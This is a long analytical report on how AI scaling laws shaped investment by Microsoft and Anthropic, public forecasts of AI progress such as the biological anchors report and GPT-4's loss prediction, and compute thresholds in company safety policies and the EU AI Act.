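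Even the GPT-3 paper persuaded few people at first. Gwern recalls that it came out "to no fanfare and much scoffing", and that most people thought OpenAI had wasted a colossal amount of computing power for moderately better test scores. Opinion turned after June 2020, when OpenAI opened its API, which let outside programmers send text to the model and get a continuation back. People filled Twitter with the poems, jokes and working computer code it produced. By December, the paper had won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and researchers were saying the result had been obvious all along. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes a fitting remark by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that the one secret of the atomic bomb that might have been worth keeping was that it could be built.

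The equations did influence how rivals used their compute. DeepMind had collected 2.35 trillion tokens of text for Gopher but trained it on only 300 billion, about an eighth, and used the rest of its compute to make the model 60 percent larger than GPT-3. This roughly follows the 2020 rule, but DeepMind may simply have copied OpenAI, which had also used exactly 300 billion tokens.

The scaling law probably affected the rivals most indirectly, through the size of GPT-3. If the colleagues who wanted smaller steps had won, and OpenAI had built a model ten times larger than GPT-2 instead of a hundred times, it would have had about 15 billion parameters. That is slightly fewer than Turing-NLG, which had not set off a scramble at any other company. The model would still have shown some few-shot learning, as the smaller GPT-3 models did, and a clever user might have made it look impressive. But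 Brown and colleagues found that the benefit of giving examples often grew with model size, so the poems and programs that won people over would have been weaker. If the equations persuaded OpenAI to take the larger step, the scaling-law work helped cause the demonstration that prompted the rivals to respond, and would have done so even if the 2020 paper had never been published. If Sutskever and Altman would have taken that step anyway, the work had much less influence on what the rivals did before ChatGPT.

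## Microsoft's investment, Anthropic's founding and the spending that followed

OpenAI could attempt a model of GPT-3's size only because Microsoft paid for the chips. *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI* (Bass, 2019) reported the deal on July 22, 2019, six months before the 2020 scaling-law paper came out, so the published paper cannot have caused that investment. But OpenAI may have shown Microsoft the results privately, and the paper may have influenced later investors.

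### How a curve lowers the risk of a training run

Whoever pays for a very large training run needs the model's loss to fall about as far as hoped, the lower loss to bring abilities that people want, and people to pay for those abilities.

Suppose a training run costs $50 million and will earn $400 million if everything works. An investor thinks the model's loss has a 50 percent chance of falling far enough, that a model with this lower loss has a 50 percent chance of being useful, and that a useful model has a 40 percent chance of selling. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 percent, so the expected return is $40 million and the investor declines. Then the laboratory shows that the losses of dozens of small models fall on a straight line, and the investor raises the first probability to 95 percent. The expected return is now $76 million, more than the cost of the run, although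 the investor has learned nothing new about whether the model will be useful or sell.

At best, the curve makes an investor certain of the first step. That doubles the expected return for someone who had given the step even odds, as Amodei says he did in 2019, but raises it by only 11 percent for someone who was already 90 percent sure.

A scaling curve also lets an investor pay in stages. In Sequoia Capital's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*, Scott recalls that OpenAI had a forecast and Microsoft could see what it would cost to test whether the next model still matched it. If a model falls short, the investor can stop before paying for a bigger one. But under the compute law in the 2020 paper, each further 11 percent cut in the loss takes ten times as much compute. Unless chips get cheaper, a laboratory that spends $1 million on one stage needs $10 million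 for the next and $100 million for the one after.

Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and started his own company, explained past spending on scaling in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He said companies love scaling because it is a very low-risk way to invest their resources compared with research. He also doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI.

Anthropic researchers had made a similar point in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, argued that predictable improvement and the appearance of useful abilities drive the rapid development of large models. Its co-authors included Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish, who had helped measure the scaling curve. They were well placed to describe its effect on the industry, because they had done that research and their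 company was raising money at the time, but they did not measure how much investment the predictability had attracted.

The "surprise" in their title refers to abilities that the loss curve doesn't predict. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than six billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8 percent of the time, and the full model 80 percent. The loss fell smoothly across these sizes, with no sign of the jump. An investor who knew GPT-3's loss in advance could still have had little idea what OpenAI would be able to sell.

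The link between scaling and revenue is even less direct. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, says in Latent Space's *Satya Nadella* (2026) that the rough rule "intelligence is log of compute" has more or less worked, but that the industry underestimated how hard it is to make models deliver value in the real world. In October 2025, he warned on TBPN, a live technology talk show, that a researcher might discover a quite different way of using compute. The scaling curve describes only one way, so a rival could still find a better one the year after an investor has paid for the chips.

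### What Nadella remembers

Nadella has explained at least three times how Microsoft came to invest its first $1 billion in OpenAI, and he mentioned scaling laws each time. In Madrona's *Inside Microsoft’s AI Bet* (2025), he says OpenAI was right to be willing to "go all in on scaling laws", and that the first paper he read was by Sutskever and Amodei on that subject. He told Latent Space that the scaling-law paper had excited him, and that the partnership came about when OpenAI proposed to put a lot of compute into Transformers.

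Only the TBPN interview seems to put the paper in 2019. In a machine-written summary, Altman cites it to Nadella that year. Nadella's claim in TBPN's transcript is weaker. He recalls Altman coming to him in 2019 and saying "we think this scaling stuff works", then adds that it is "a little hazy when I read the paper". He again names Amodei and Sutskever as its authors.

OpenAI may have shown Microsoft unpublished results. The best support for this is Scott's recollection that OpenAI had "a very principled analysis" of how its models changed with scale, along with experiments that confirmed its forecasts, and that GPT-3 and GPT-4 later came out as forecast. The timing is tight but possible. By their own account, Kaplan and colleagues had finished their work by September 2019, and Microsoft spent months before the July deal examining OpenAI's technology and finances. However, Scott was speaking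 after GPT-4, when the investment had obviously paid off. He also remembers OpenAI forecasting that models would become useful for more and more tasks, whereas the 2020 paper predicts their loss.

Or Nadella may simply have read the paper when it came out in 2020 and remembered it as a year earlier. A third possibility is that before the deal he read the GPT-2 paper of February 2019, which compared four sizes of model and reported steady gains from size, and later confused it with the more famous 2020 paper. That would explain his mistake about the authors, since Sutskever and Amodei both worked on the GPT-2 paper but Sutskever did not co-write the 2020 one.

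In the most likely account, which combines the first two, OpenAI presented some evidence about scale in 2019 and Nadella read the finished paper later. On any of these accounts, publication did not contribute to Microsoft's first $1 billion investment. If the scaling laws did, it was because OpenAI used them in a private sales pitch, which it could have made without ever publishing them.

### What Microsoft's documents contain

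The documents from the time are about Google. On June 12, 2019, Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates about BERT, a language model that Google had published the year before. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), the email thread that later became a legal exhibit, shows that Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of the largest version, with 340 million parameters, because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had already had the model for at least six months before that. It had used the year to put BERT into its products, and its score on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked had just jumped by ten points. Scott thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale". Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, saying it explained why he wanted to do the deal.

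The email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, according to Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*. Redactions cover most of its four pages. The visible part does not mention a scaling law or a forecast, but the redacted text could easily include a forecast.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft made public a memo from the same month, in which Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported from the trial in May 2026 that they warned the board Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results, and that building its own program without OpenAI would be slow and risky because the company lacked experience and talent. They also argued that Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, needed a customer demanding enough to show what infrastructure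 to build. In the passages GeekWire quotes, they make no prediction about larger models.

Microsoft alternately pursued and rebuffed OpenAI, according to GeekWire's earlier review of more than 200 documents from the case. In January 2018, OpenAI wanted another $35 million to $50 million in credits for computing on Azure. The Xbox team was interested but would not cover the cost. PC Gamer quotes Nadella's complaint that Microsoft was "just renting/discounting" hardware to OpenAI and learning nothing from it. Scott was "highly skeptical" that a breakthrough was near. A year and a half later, Microsoft was offering far more money on terms that addressed Nadella's complaint, because Microsoft would now learn from OpenAI's work how to build its machines.

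Scott told Sequoia Capital that the publication of BERT in 2018 had changed his mind in between. He already believed that Microsoft was moving too slowly on AI, and BERT was a "real crystallization" of that belief. He reorganized Microsoft's AI work soon afterwards and made the OpenAI deal about a year later. BERT came from Google researchers who had a product to improve, so Scott's change of mind did not depend on safety-motivated researchers.

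OpenAI's work on language also mattered to Microsoft, which had been working on language since the 1990s, largely because Gates cared about it. Nadella told TBPN that he would not have committed himself so fully to OpenAI if it had stayed with robots and video games. In April 2019, two months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI gave Gates a demonstration, but it did not convince him. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*, repeats Nadella's recollection that Gates expected him to "burn this billion dollars". Nadella says that the board was easier to persuade, and that he had not expected anything like a hundredfold return.

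The amount was also small for Microsoft, whose revenue by 2025 was about a billion dollars every business day. A company that size can afford to invest speculatively in a partner without a reliable forecast. One of TBPN's hosts says investors he knows had considered OpenAI earlier but gave up because of its complicated legal structure, a problem that no forecast about neural networks would have solved.

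So Microsoft had enough reasons to look for a partner without the scaling laws. Those reasons explain less well why it chose OpenAI and agreed to pay for a single enormous machine. OpenAI's confidence about scale probably helped persuade it to do both. Without the measurements, Altman's pitch would have been weaker, but GPT-2, Google's lead and Azure's need for a demanding customer would have remained.

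### From one billion to thirteen

Microsoft already had a product when it committed much larger sums. Nadella told TBPN that the move from investing $1 billion to investing $10 billion began at GitHub, Microsoft's site for programmers, where he first saw Copilot in 2021. Copilot completed lines of code using Codex, a descendant of GPT-3. In Madrona's interview, Nadella says this was when he began to feel conviction about both scaling and the chance of building something useful.

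He also says that Microsoft had fully committed its roughly $13 billion before ChatGPT became popular. The court record only partly supports this. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion, and he wrote that he didn't want it to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire's report on his testimony. But the memo to the board projecting a $92 billion return on the $13 billion dates from January 2023, when ChatGPT was already popular. Microsoft had evidently decided in principle before then, and ChatGPT must have made the final approval easier.

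The $92 billion return is about seven times the investment, and a footnote allowed it to grow by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double it in four years. The number rested on a contract and on guesses about sales, neither of which could be derived from a loss curve. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. He called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers.

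Scott made the point more generally when he told Sequoia Capital that a company can no longer afford ten separate bets when compute and data have to grow exponentially. He said Microsoft had been spending a lot on AI but had spread the money over many projects, partly to avoid hurting the feelings of clever people. If he is right, belief in scaling can change AI research without increasing total spending, by moving money from many small projects to one large one.

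### Anthropic on a clock

The group that left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic saw the scaling laws as a reason to hurry. The founders have said that the laws put them "on a clock", since the cost of training a competitive model would keep rising. A new laboratory could still hope to raise enough money for a model of GPT-3's class, but after two more tenfold increases in cost it would need a hundred times as much.

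Anthropic's founders wanted to study and influence the most capable models, and their own scaling laws implied that a small, cheap institute would soon be unable to train one. That prospect pushed these safety-motivated researchers toward commercial funding and made them competitors in the race they feared. Jack Clark, one of the founders, told Kantrowitz that much of what followed felt inevitable from the inside: "We've done scaling laws. We could see the path to the models getting good."

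Anthropic's first investors may not have needed evidence from the scaling laws. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, invested early and says that investors in such a young company have "essentially no data" and must decide based on the people. He had met Amodei socially and thought Anthropic would make an interesting research lab. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange later collapsed in a fraud scandal, reportedly directed $500 million to Anthropic for a 13.56 percent stake, valuing the company at about $3.7 billion. Amodei describes him as optimistic about AI and interested in safety. Some of this money came to Anthropic because its founders were worried about AI, so not all of it can be attributed to the scaling laws.

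Amodei has said his pitch was that Anthropic had the talent to build leading models at a tenth of the cost. Under the scaling law, a laboratory using the same methods with a tenth of the compute should end up with a loss about 12 percent higher, so Anthropic was in effect promising methods good enough to close that gap. Investors could use the law to estimate the gap, but they had to trust the founders to close it.

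The argument from scale was more explicit in a later fundraising document, which TechCrunch obtained in 2023. In it, Anthropic said that building a model ten times more capable than the best then available would require spending about a billion dollars over 18 months, and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. This implied that investors who waited might miss their chance to back a leading company.

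By mid-2025, Amodei had raised nearly $20 billion, including $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google. By then investors could also look at Anthropic's annualized revenue, which rose from $1.4 billion in March to nearly $4.5 billion in July.

### Spending in 2026

The largest training runs that Amodei and Hernandez surveyed in 2018 used hardware costing a few million dollars. Fortune (October 2026), in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion in capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is roughly $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. In November 2025, an interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast had put the large cloud companies' spending for the coming year at $500 billion and called it unmatched in earlier technological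 revolutions. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, reported that these four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October. Some of that is for leases of up to 30 years, and some is unrelated to AI.

Very little of this spending follows directly from the 2020 paper. Even if the scaling laws were responsible for all of the $13 billion that Microsoft had promised OpenAI by January 2023, that would be less than 2 percent of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. A growing share of the new data centers will be used to answer customers' questions instead of training models, and Scott expects that work to need far more computing than training does. The scaling laws predict training loss but not how many customers there will be, so the companies have to judge that from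 sales, and they learned from ChatGPT how large the sales could be.

Yet sales do not cover the spending. A Microsoft executive testified in May 2026 that the company's total spending on OpenAI, including infrastructure and the cost of running OpenAI's models, would pass $100 billion by June. GeekWire compared this with a report by The Information that Microsoft had earned a little over $30 billion from the relationship between 2023 and 2025. Companies that spend so far ahead of their income must expect much better models or many more customers. The scaling laws support the first expectation and are probably one reason the companies keep paying for larger training runs instead of only serving the models they have.

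The $740 billion should not be divided into separate shares for the scaling laws and ChatGPT, because ChatGPT grew out of GPT-3. If OpenAI needed the laws to build so large a model, some of the spending that seems to result from ChatGPT's sales is also due to the laws. If OpenAI would have built it anyway, the laws account for little of today's spending, mostly by giving confidence to companies that already have a product to sell.

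## Forecasts made from scaling laws: from the 2020 biological anchors report to GPT-4 and after

Besides guiding investors, scaling laws were supposed to help people who worried about AI see powerful systems coming in time to prepare. OpenAI has shown convincingly that a company can forecast a model's loss before training it. The record on giving the public years of warning is mixed, and it is hard to find examples of forecasts leading to safer decisions.

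### From compute to a date

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, the funder that Amodei had advised, asked its senior researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blogger's review of her answer, says the foundation probably had most of the money in AI safety, so its decisions mattered a lot. Cotra (2020) posted the answer on September 18 as *Draft report on AI timelines*. The report, more than 200 pages long with a model written in Python, estimates when someone could first afford to train transformative AI, AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

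The calculation has four inputs: the compute needed to train such a model with 2020 methods, how fast better methods reduce that amount, how fast computing gets cheaper, and the most anyone will spend. The forecast date is the first year in which that spending would buy enough compute. Because Cotra gave ranges for the uncertain inputs, the result is a probability for each year.

Consider a simplified version with rates close to hers. Suppose that a transformative model would need 10³⁴ FLOP with the methods of 2020, and that the largest run of 2025 is equivalent to 10²⁷ FLOP with those methods. The gap is a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings. If spending doubles every two years, and every two and a half years computing per dollar doubles and better methods halve the requirement, the gap shrinks by 1.3 doublings a year and closes after about 18 years, in 2043. A requirement a thousand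 times larger would delay that by less than eight years.

Cotra estimated the requirement from comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The lowest is the computation that a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest is the computation done by every nervous system in the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She put most of the weight on values in between, for training a neural network that computes about as fast as a brain on as much data as a network of that size would need. According to a summary by Epoch AI, she gave the anchors 90 percent of the weight in total and left 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

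Scaling-law work helped Cotra estimate how much training data would be needed. No one had trained a network of that size, so she extrapolated from smaller ones, assuming that the data needed grows as the number of parameters to the power of about 0.8. That is also the ratio of the exponents for parameters and data in the 2020 paper (0.076 ÷ 0.095). A model a thousand times larger would then need about 250 times as much data, whereas Baidu's 2017 result would imply about 22,000 times as much. In the simplified calculation, this difference moves the forecast by five years. This improved the forecast, but only modestly, because the lowest and highest anchors are 17 powers of ten apart.

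Cotra could have made her forecast even if OpenAI had not published, because she was in touch with the 2020 paper's authors before it came out and could have learned the results from them. But her readers needed a public source to check her numbers.

The report's median date was around 2050. In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world. A later review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits the report with getting the scaling hypothesis right and predicting the AI boom, and finds that its assumptions mostly held up better than its critics' objections. But the review also concludes that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and that current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

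The report was also rather quiet as a public warning. Cotra asked readers not to spread its key graphs on Facebook or Twitter, because it might contain errors and did not represent Open Philanthropy's official view. She did explain the model publicly and at length in May 2021 on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk. But the report first reached people who were already worried about AI, and they could easily have taken its median date of 2050 as a reason not to hurry.

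### The same data, a different forecast

Between about 2018 and 2021, some people used OpenAI's public data to argue that general AI was probably a long way off. They started from the 3.4-month doubling time in *AI and compute*. At that rate, if chips got no cheaper, a run that cost $3 million in 2018 would cost a trillion dollars after 18 more doublings, or just over five years. Allowing for cheaper chips, they put the trillion-dollar run at around 2025. They reasoned that nobody could pay for more doublings after that, so unless general AI arrived first, progress would stall and a new AI winter would begin.

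Two of the inputs were wrong, and both errors made future progress look slower. Later researchers put the doubling time at six to ten months. At six months, the same 18 doublings take nine years. After DeepMind corrected the rule for allocating compute, the same compute budget produced a better model than readers of the 2020 paper would have expected.

People who predicted fast progress in those years deserve credit for being right, but those who disagreed had reasoned sensibly from the same graphs. To forecast a short timeline from the public data, people also had to assume that the next few drops in loss would bring very large gains in ability, which no scaling law implied.

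### Predicting GPT-4's loss

OpenAI made the most impressive forecast of loss while it was training GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how its engineers trained a series of small models by the same method and fitted the equation

loss = a × C^b + c

where *C* is the training compute, *b* is negative, and *c* is the minimum loss that Henighan and colleagues had added to the 2020 law. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, and without looking at any partial results from it, the team extended the curve to GPT-4's full compute. The final loss, measured on OpenAI's own code, fell almost exactly on the curve. Rosenfeld and colleagues' test on images in 2019 had spanned a factor of only about 128 in compute.

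The main reason for this work was that a company can't tune a run of GPT-4's size by trial and error, because each trial would cost as much as the run itself. If the full run costs $100 million, a model with a ten-thousandth of the compute costs about $10,000, so engineers can afford to make mistakes at that scale.

None of this depended on publication, because OpenAI had its own models, its own data and several of the researchers who wrote the 2020 paper. The GPT-4 report also did not give outsiders enough information to repeat the forecast for a later model. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, citing competition and safety, and its graph showed compute only relative to GPT-4's. Readers could see that the method had worked, but they could not work out where on the graph a model trained with $1 billion of compute would fall.

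### From loss to abilities

OpenAI also wanted to predict something that people care about more than loss. It chose HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python programs, and found an approximate power law for the logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts in which a model solves a given problem:

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

An ability that improves steadily on the logarithmic scale can seem to appear suddenly if one looks only at pass rates. Suppose that the average is 4 for a small model and that every hundredfold increase in compute halves it. The typical pass rate then rises from 2 percent to 14 percent to 37 percent.

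The team set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. Before GPT-4 finished training, the team registered predictions based on models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

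The team could not precisely measure pass rates near zero, so it used only problems that every model, including the smallest, solved at least once in many attempts. The method could therefore forecast how an existing ability would grow, but not the arrival of one that the small models lacked completely. This limit matters for safety because people worried about the next model would want to foresee new abilities, such as planning a serious cyberattack.

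Other results in the report were harder to anticipate. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model judges whether a bet was wise after a wise bet has lost or an unwise one has won. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. GPT-4 also scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th. On one high-school mathematics contest it scored 60 points out of 150, double GPT-3.5's 30, but on a similar contest it scored 30, down from GPT-3.5's 36.

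*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give the wrong answers. Suppose that as models grow, the probability of the right answer rises smoothly from 20 to 30 percent, while that of the most tempting wrong answer rises from 10 to 35 percent. The largest model would then fail a question that the smallest one passed. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting how the probability of every wrong answer changes too, but a scaling law for loss covers only the right answer.

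Since then, companies have further weakened the link between loss and ability by adding more reinforcement learning after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks and the training program rewards success. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Even a correct forecast of both models' losses would have missed most of that improvement. Epoch AI finds that capabilities began improving faster around the time reasoning models appeared. One of its four measures, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no such change, perhaps because companies had not trained their models for those conditions.

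### How public forecasts turned out

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, is probably the best evidence that scaling trends could give the public early warning. Nardo (2026) reviews its claims in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. Kokotajlo expected text predictors to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and then to act as agents. He expected AI companies to earn enough by 2023 to recover the cost of training runs above $100 million, and the largest run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These predictions were all roughly right, but he was mostly wrong about politics and culture. He predicted a larger surge of AI propaganda than occurred, and an internet divided into separate ideological networks, which did not happen.

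Nardo attributes such successes to taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously even when the result sounded like science fiction. Because Kokotajlo wrote the forecast before he joined OpenAI, he depended on published work. By 2021 that included the GPT-3 paper, so he could have made most of the same forecast without the January 2020 paper. He is also one of many forecasters, and people tend to remember the ones who did well.

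In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a wider group over 18 months. The table gives some of the forecasts, including a few of his own.

| Event | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
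| Length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about the two tests than most other forecasters. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Their record is hard to interpret because they had seen results that outsiders could not, but also had a commercial reason to promise a lot.

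The AI researchers answered the question about mathematics in December 2024, nearly five years after the 2020 paper. They had published at the field's main conferences, and many must have known the scaling laws. The paper's publication evidently did not give most of them an accurate sense of what was coming.

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old and new trends. He also underrated small gains at low scores. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large as one from 10 to 20 percent, which is why OpenAI used the logarithm of the pass rate for GPT-4.

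METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had the same difficulty with its time horizon, which measures the length of tasks models can complete by how long they take humans. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the nonprofit first estimated that the horizon doubled every 7 months, and now estimates about 3.5 months for recent models. Over two years, the horizon would grow 11-fold at the older rate and more than 100-fold at the newer one. Both trends are straight lines on a logarithmic graph, but neither comes from a scaling law, because the graph shows the horizon against time instead of compute.

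Scaling enthusiasts also sometimes overestimated the pace of progress, as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they raised the estimate to roughly 75 percent in July 2026. At 75 percent, a year of the scenario takes 16 months. Todd still ranks it among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

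### The 2026 break in the loss curve

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) calls the measure log-perplexity, another name for the loss. As with GPT-4, the test text came from OpenAI's own code.

Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), working with Tom Cunningham at METR, fitted a line with one bend to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. The first rate raises the probability that a model typically gives to the right token by about 2 percent a year, and the second by about 17 percent.

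A standard scaling law predicts a slowdown, because each multiplication of compute by the same factor lowers the loss by less than the one before. For compute alone to make the drop seven times larger, a company that had been quadrupling its compute each year would have to multiply it by at least 4⁷, or about 16,000. Either something else must have changed or the earlier years were unusually slow.

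In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues for the second explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then used computing power that had been growing in the meantime. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat but doesn't claim it is certain. The explanation fits the flat stretch in the data well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

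The flat stretch may also be partly a measurement artifact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the newer models would look worse than they were, and early progress would look slower than it was. The forecaster Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small. According to the blog, this probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

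OpenAI plotted the losses against dates. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says he would love to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that graph, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's models improved more than a scaling law would predict or the company began using far more compute.

The acceleration does not show up in every measure of ability either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that two capability indexes stayed on their earlier trends while the loss departed from its trend. METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models may differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, to improve their answers. From 2023 to 2025, abilities rose quickly while OpenAI's loss hardly moved, and in 2026 the loss fell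 sharply without a matching jump in the indexes. The loss is still informative, but over a year or two it has been a poor guide to how fast models' abilities improve.

### Using loss to make safety decisions

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI wrote that knowing a model's abilities before training "can improve decisions around alignment, safety, and deployment". It planned to register forecasts for a range of abilities before future large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. The report's section on predictable scaling gives no example of a safety decision that the GPT-4 forecasts changed, and a forecast of the pass rate on short Python programs probably could not have changed one. Eliezer Yudkowsky was harsher after seeing OpenAI's loss record in 2026, writing that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

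Pachocki made the most concrete attempt to base safety decisions on scale, apart from rules in company policies and laws that are triggered by training compute. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each developer not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a certain milestone. He acknowledged that the published losses would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. In 2023 OpenAI had cited competition as a reason for withholding GPT-4's details.

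Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing his company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A scaling law would help here because a developer can measure a finished model's loss directly but needs a forecast to know beforehand whether the next model will cross a limit. Kaplan also sees drawbacks, including that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica adds two that Anthropic has raised: developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways of training.

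Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on pretraining loss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ability at a fixed pretraining loss rose about 52 percent as fast as the ability of the best models. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

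Shared limits of this kind require companies to publish the measured losses of their current models, because a company cannot compare its models with a rival's if the rival keeps its losses secret. But companies could publish those losses even if they had kept the 2020 equations secret.

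## Compute thresholds in company safety policies and in law

Developers have to reserve chips before training a model, so they know how much compute it will use long before they can measure its loss, which requires training it at least partway. If more compute usually makes models more capable, a company or government can require special tests for any model above a compute threshold before anyone knows what that model can do.

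EU lawmakers used this reasoning in their AI Act. They explain in Recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, that training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance. A developer can therefore tell early that a model will cross the legal threshold, and it must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of knowing.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI safety levels, loosely modeled on the US government's levels for handling dangerous pathogens. A model that substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe, for example by helping people make biological weapons, would need the stricter security and safeguards of level 3. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model came close to the next level before the measures that level required were ready.

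Anthropic decided when to test its models by tracking effective compute, roughly the compute that a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. If a laboratory doubles its training compute and also finds a method that reaches the same loss with half as much compute, its effective compute quadruples. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and from giving models tools.

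To measure effective compute, a laboratory has to convert a loss into an amount of compute, and for that it needs a scaling law. With the exponent of 0.050 from the 2020 paper, the conversion is

rise in effective compute = (old loss ÷ new loss)^(1/0.050) = (old loss ÷ new loss)^20

If the old model has a loss of 2.00, a new model reaches the fourfold mark at 1.866. At 1.80, the rise is more than eightfold. The result is very sensitive to the exponent. If the exponent were 0.040, the drop from 2.00 to 1.866 would mean a 5.7-fold rise instead of a fourfold one. A company would normally fit the curve to its own models, but it would still have to estimate the exponent accurately.

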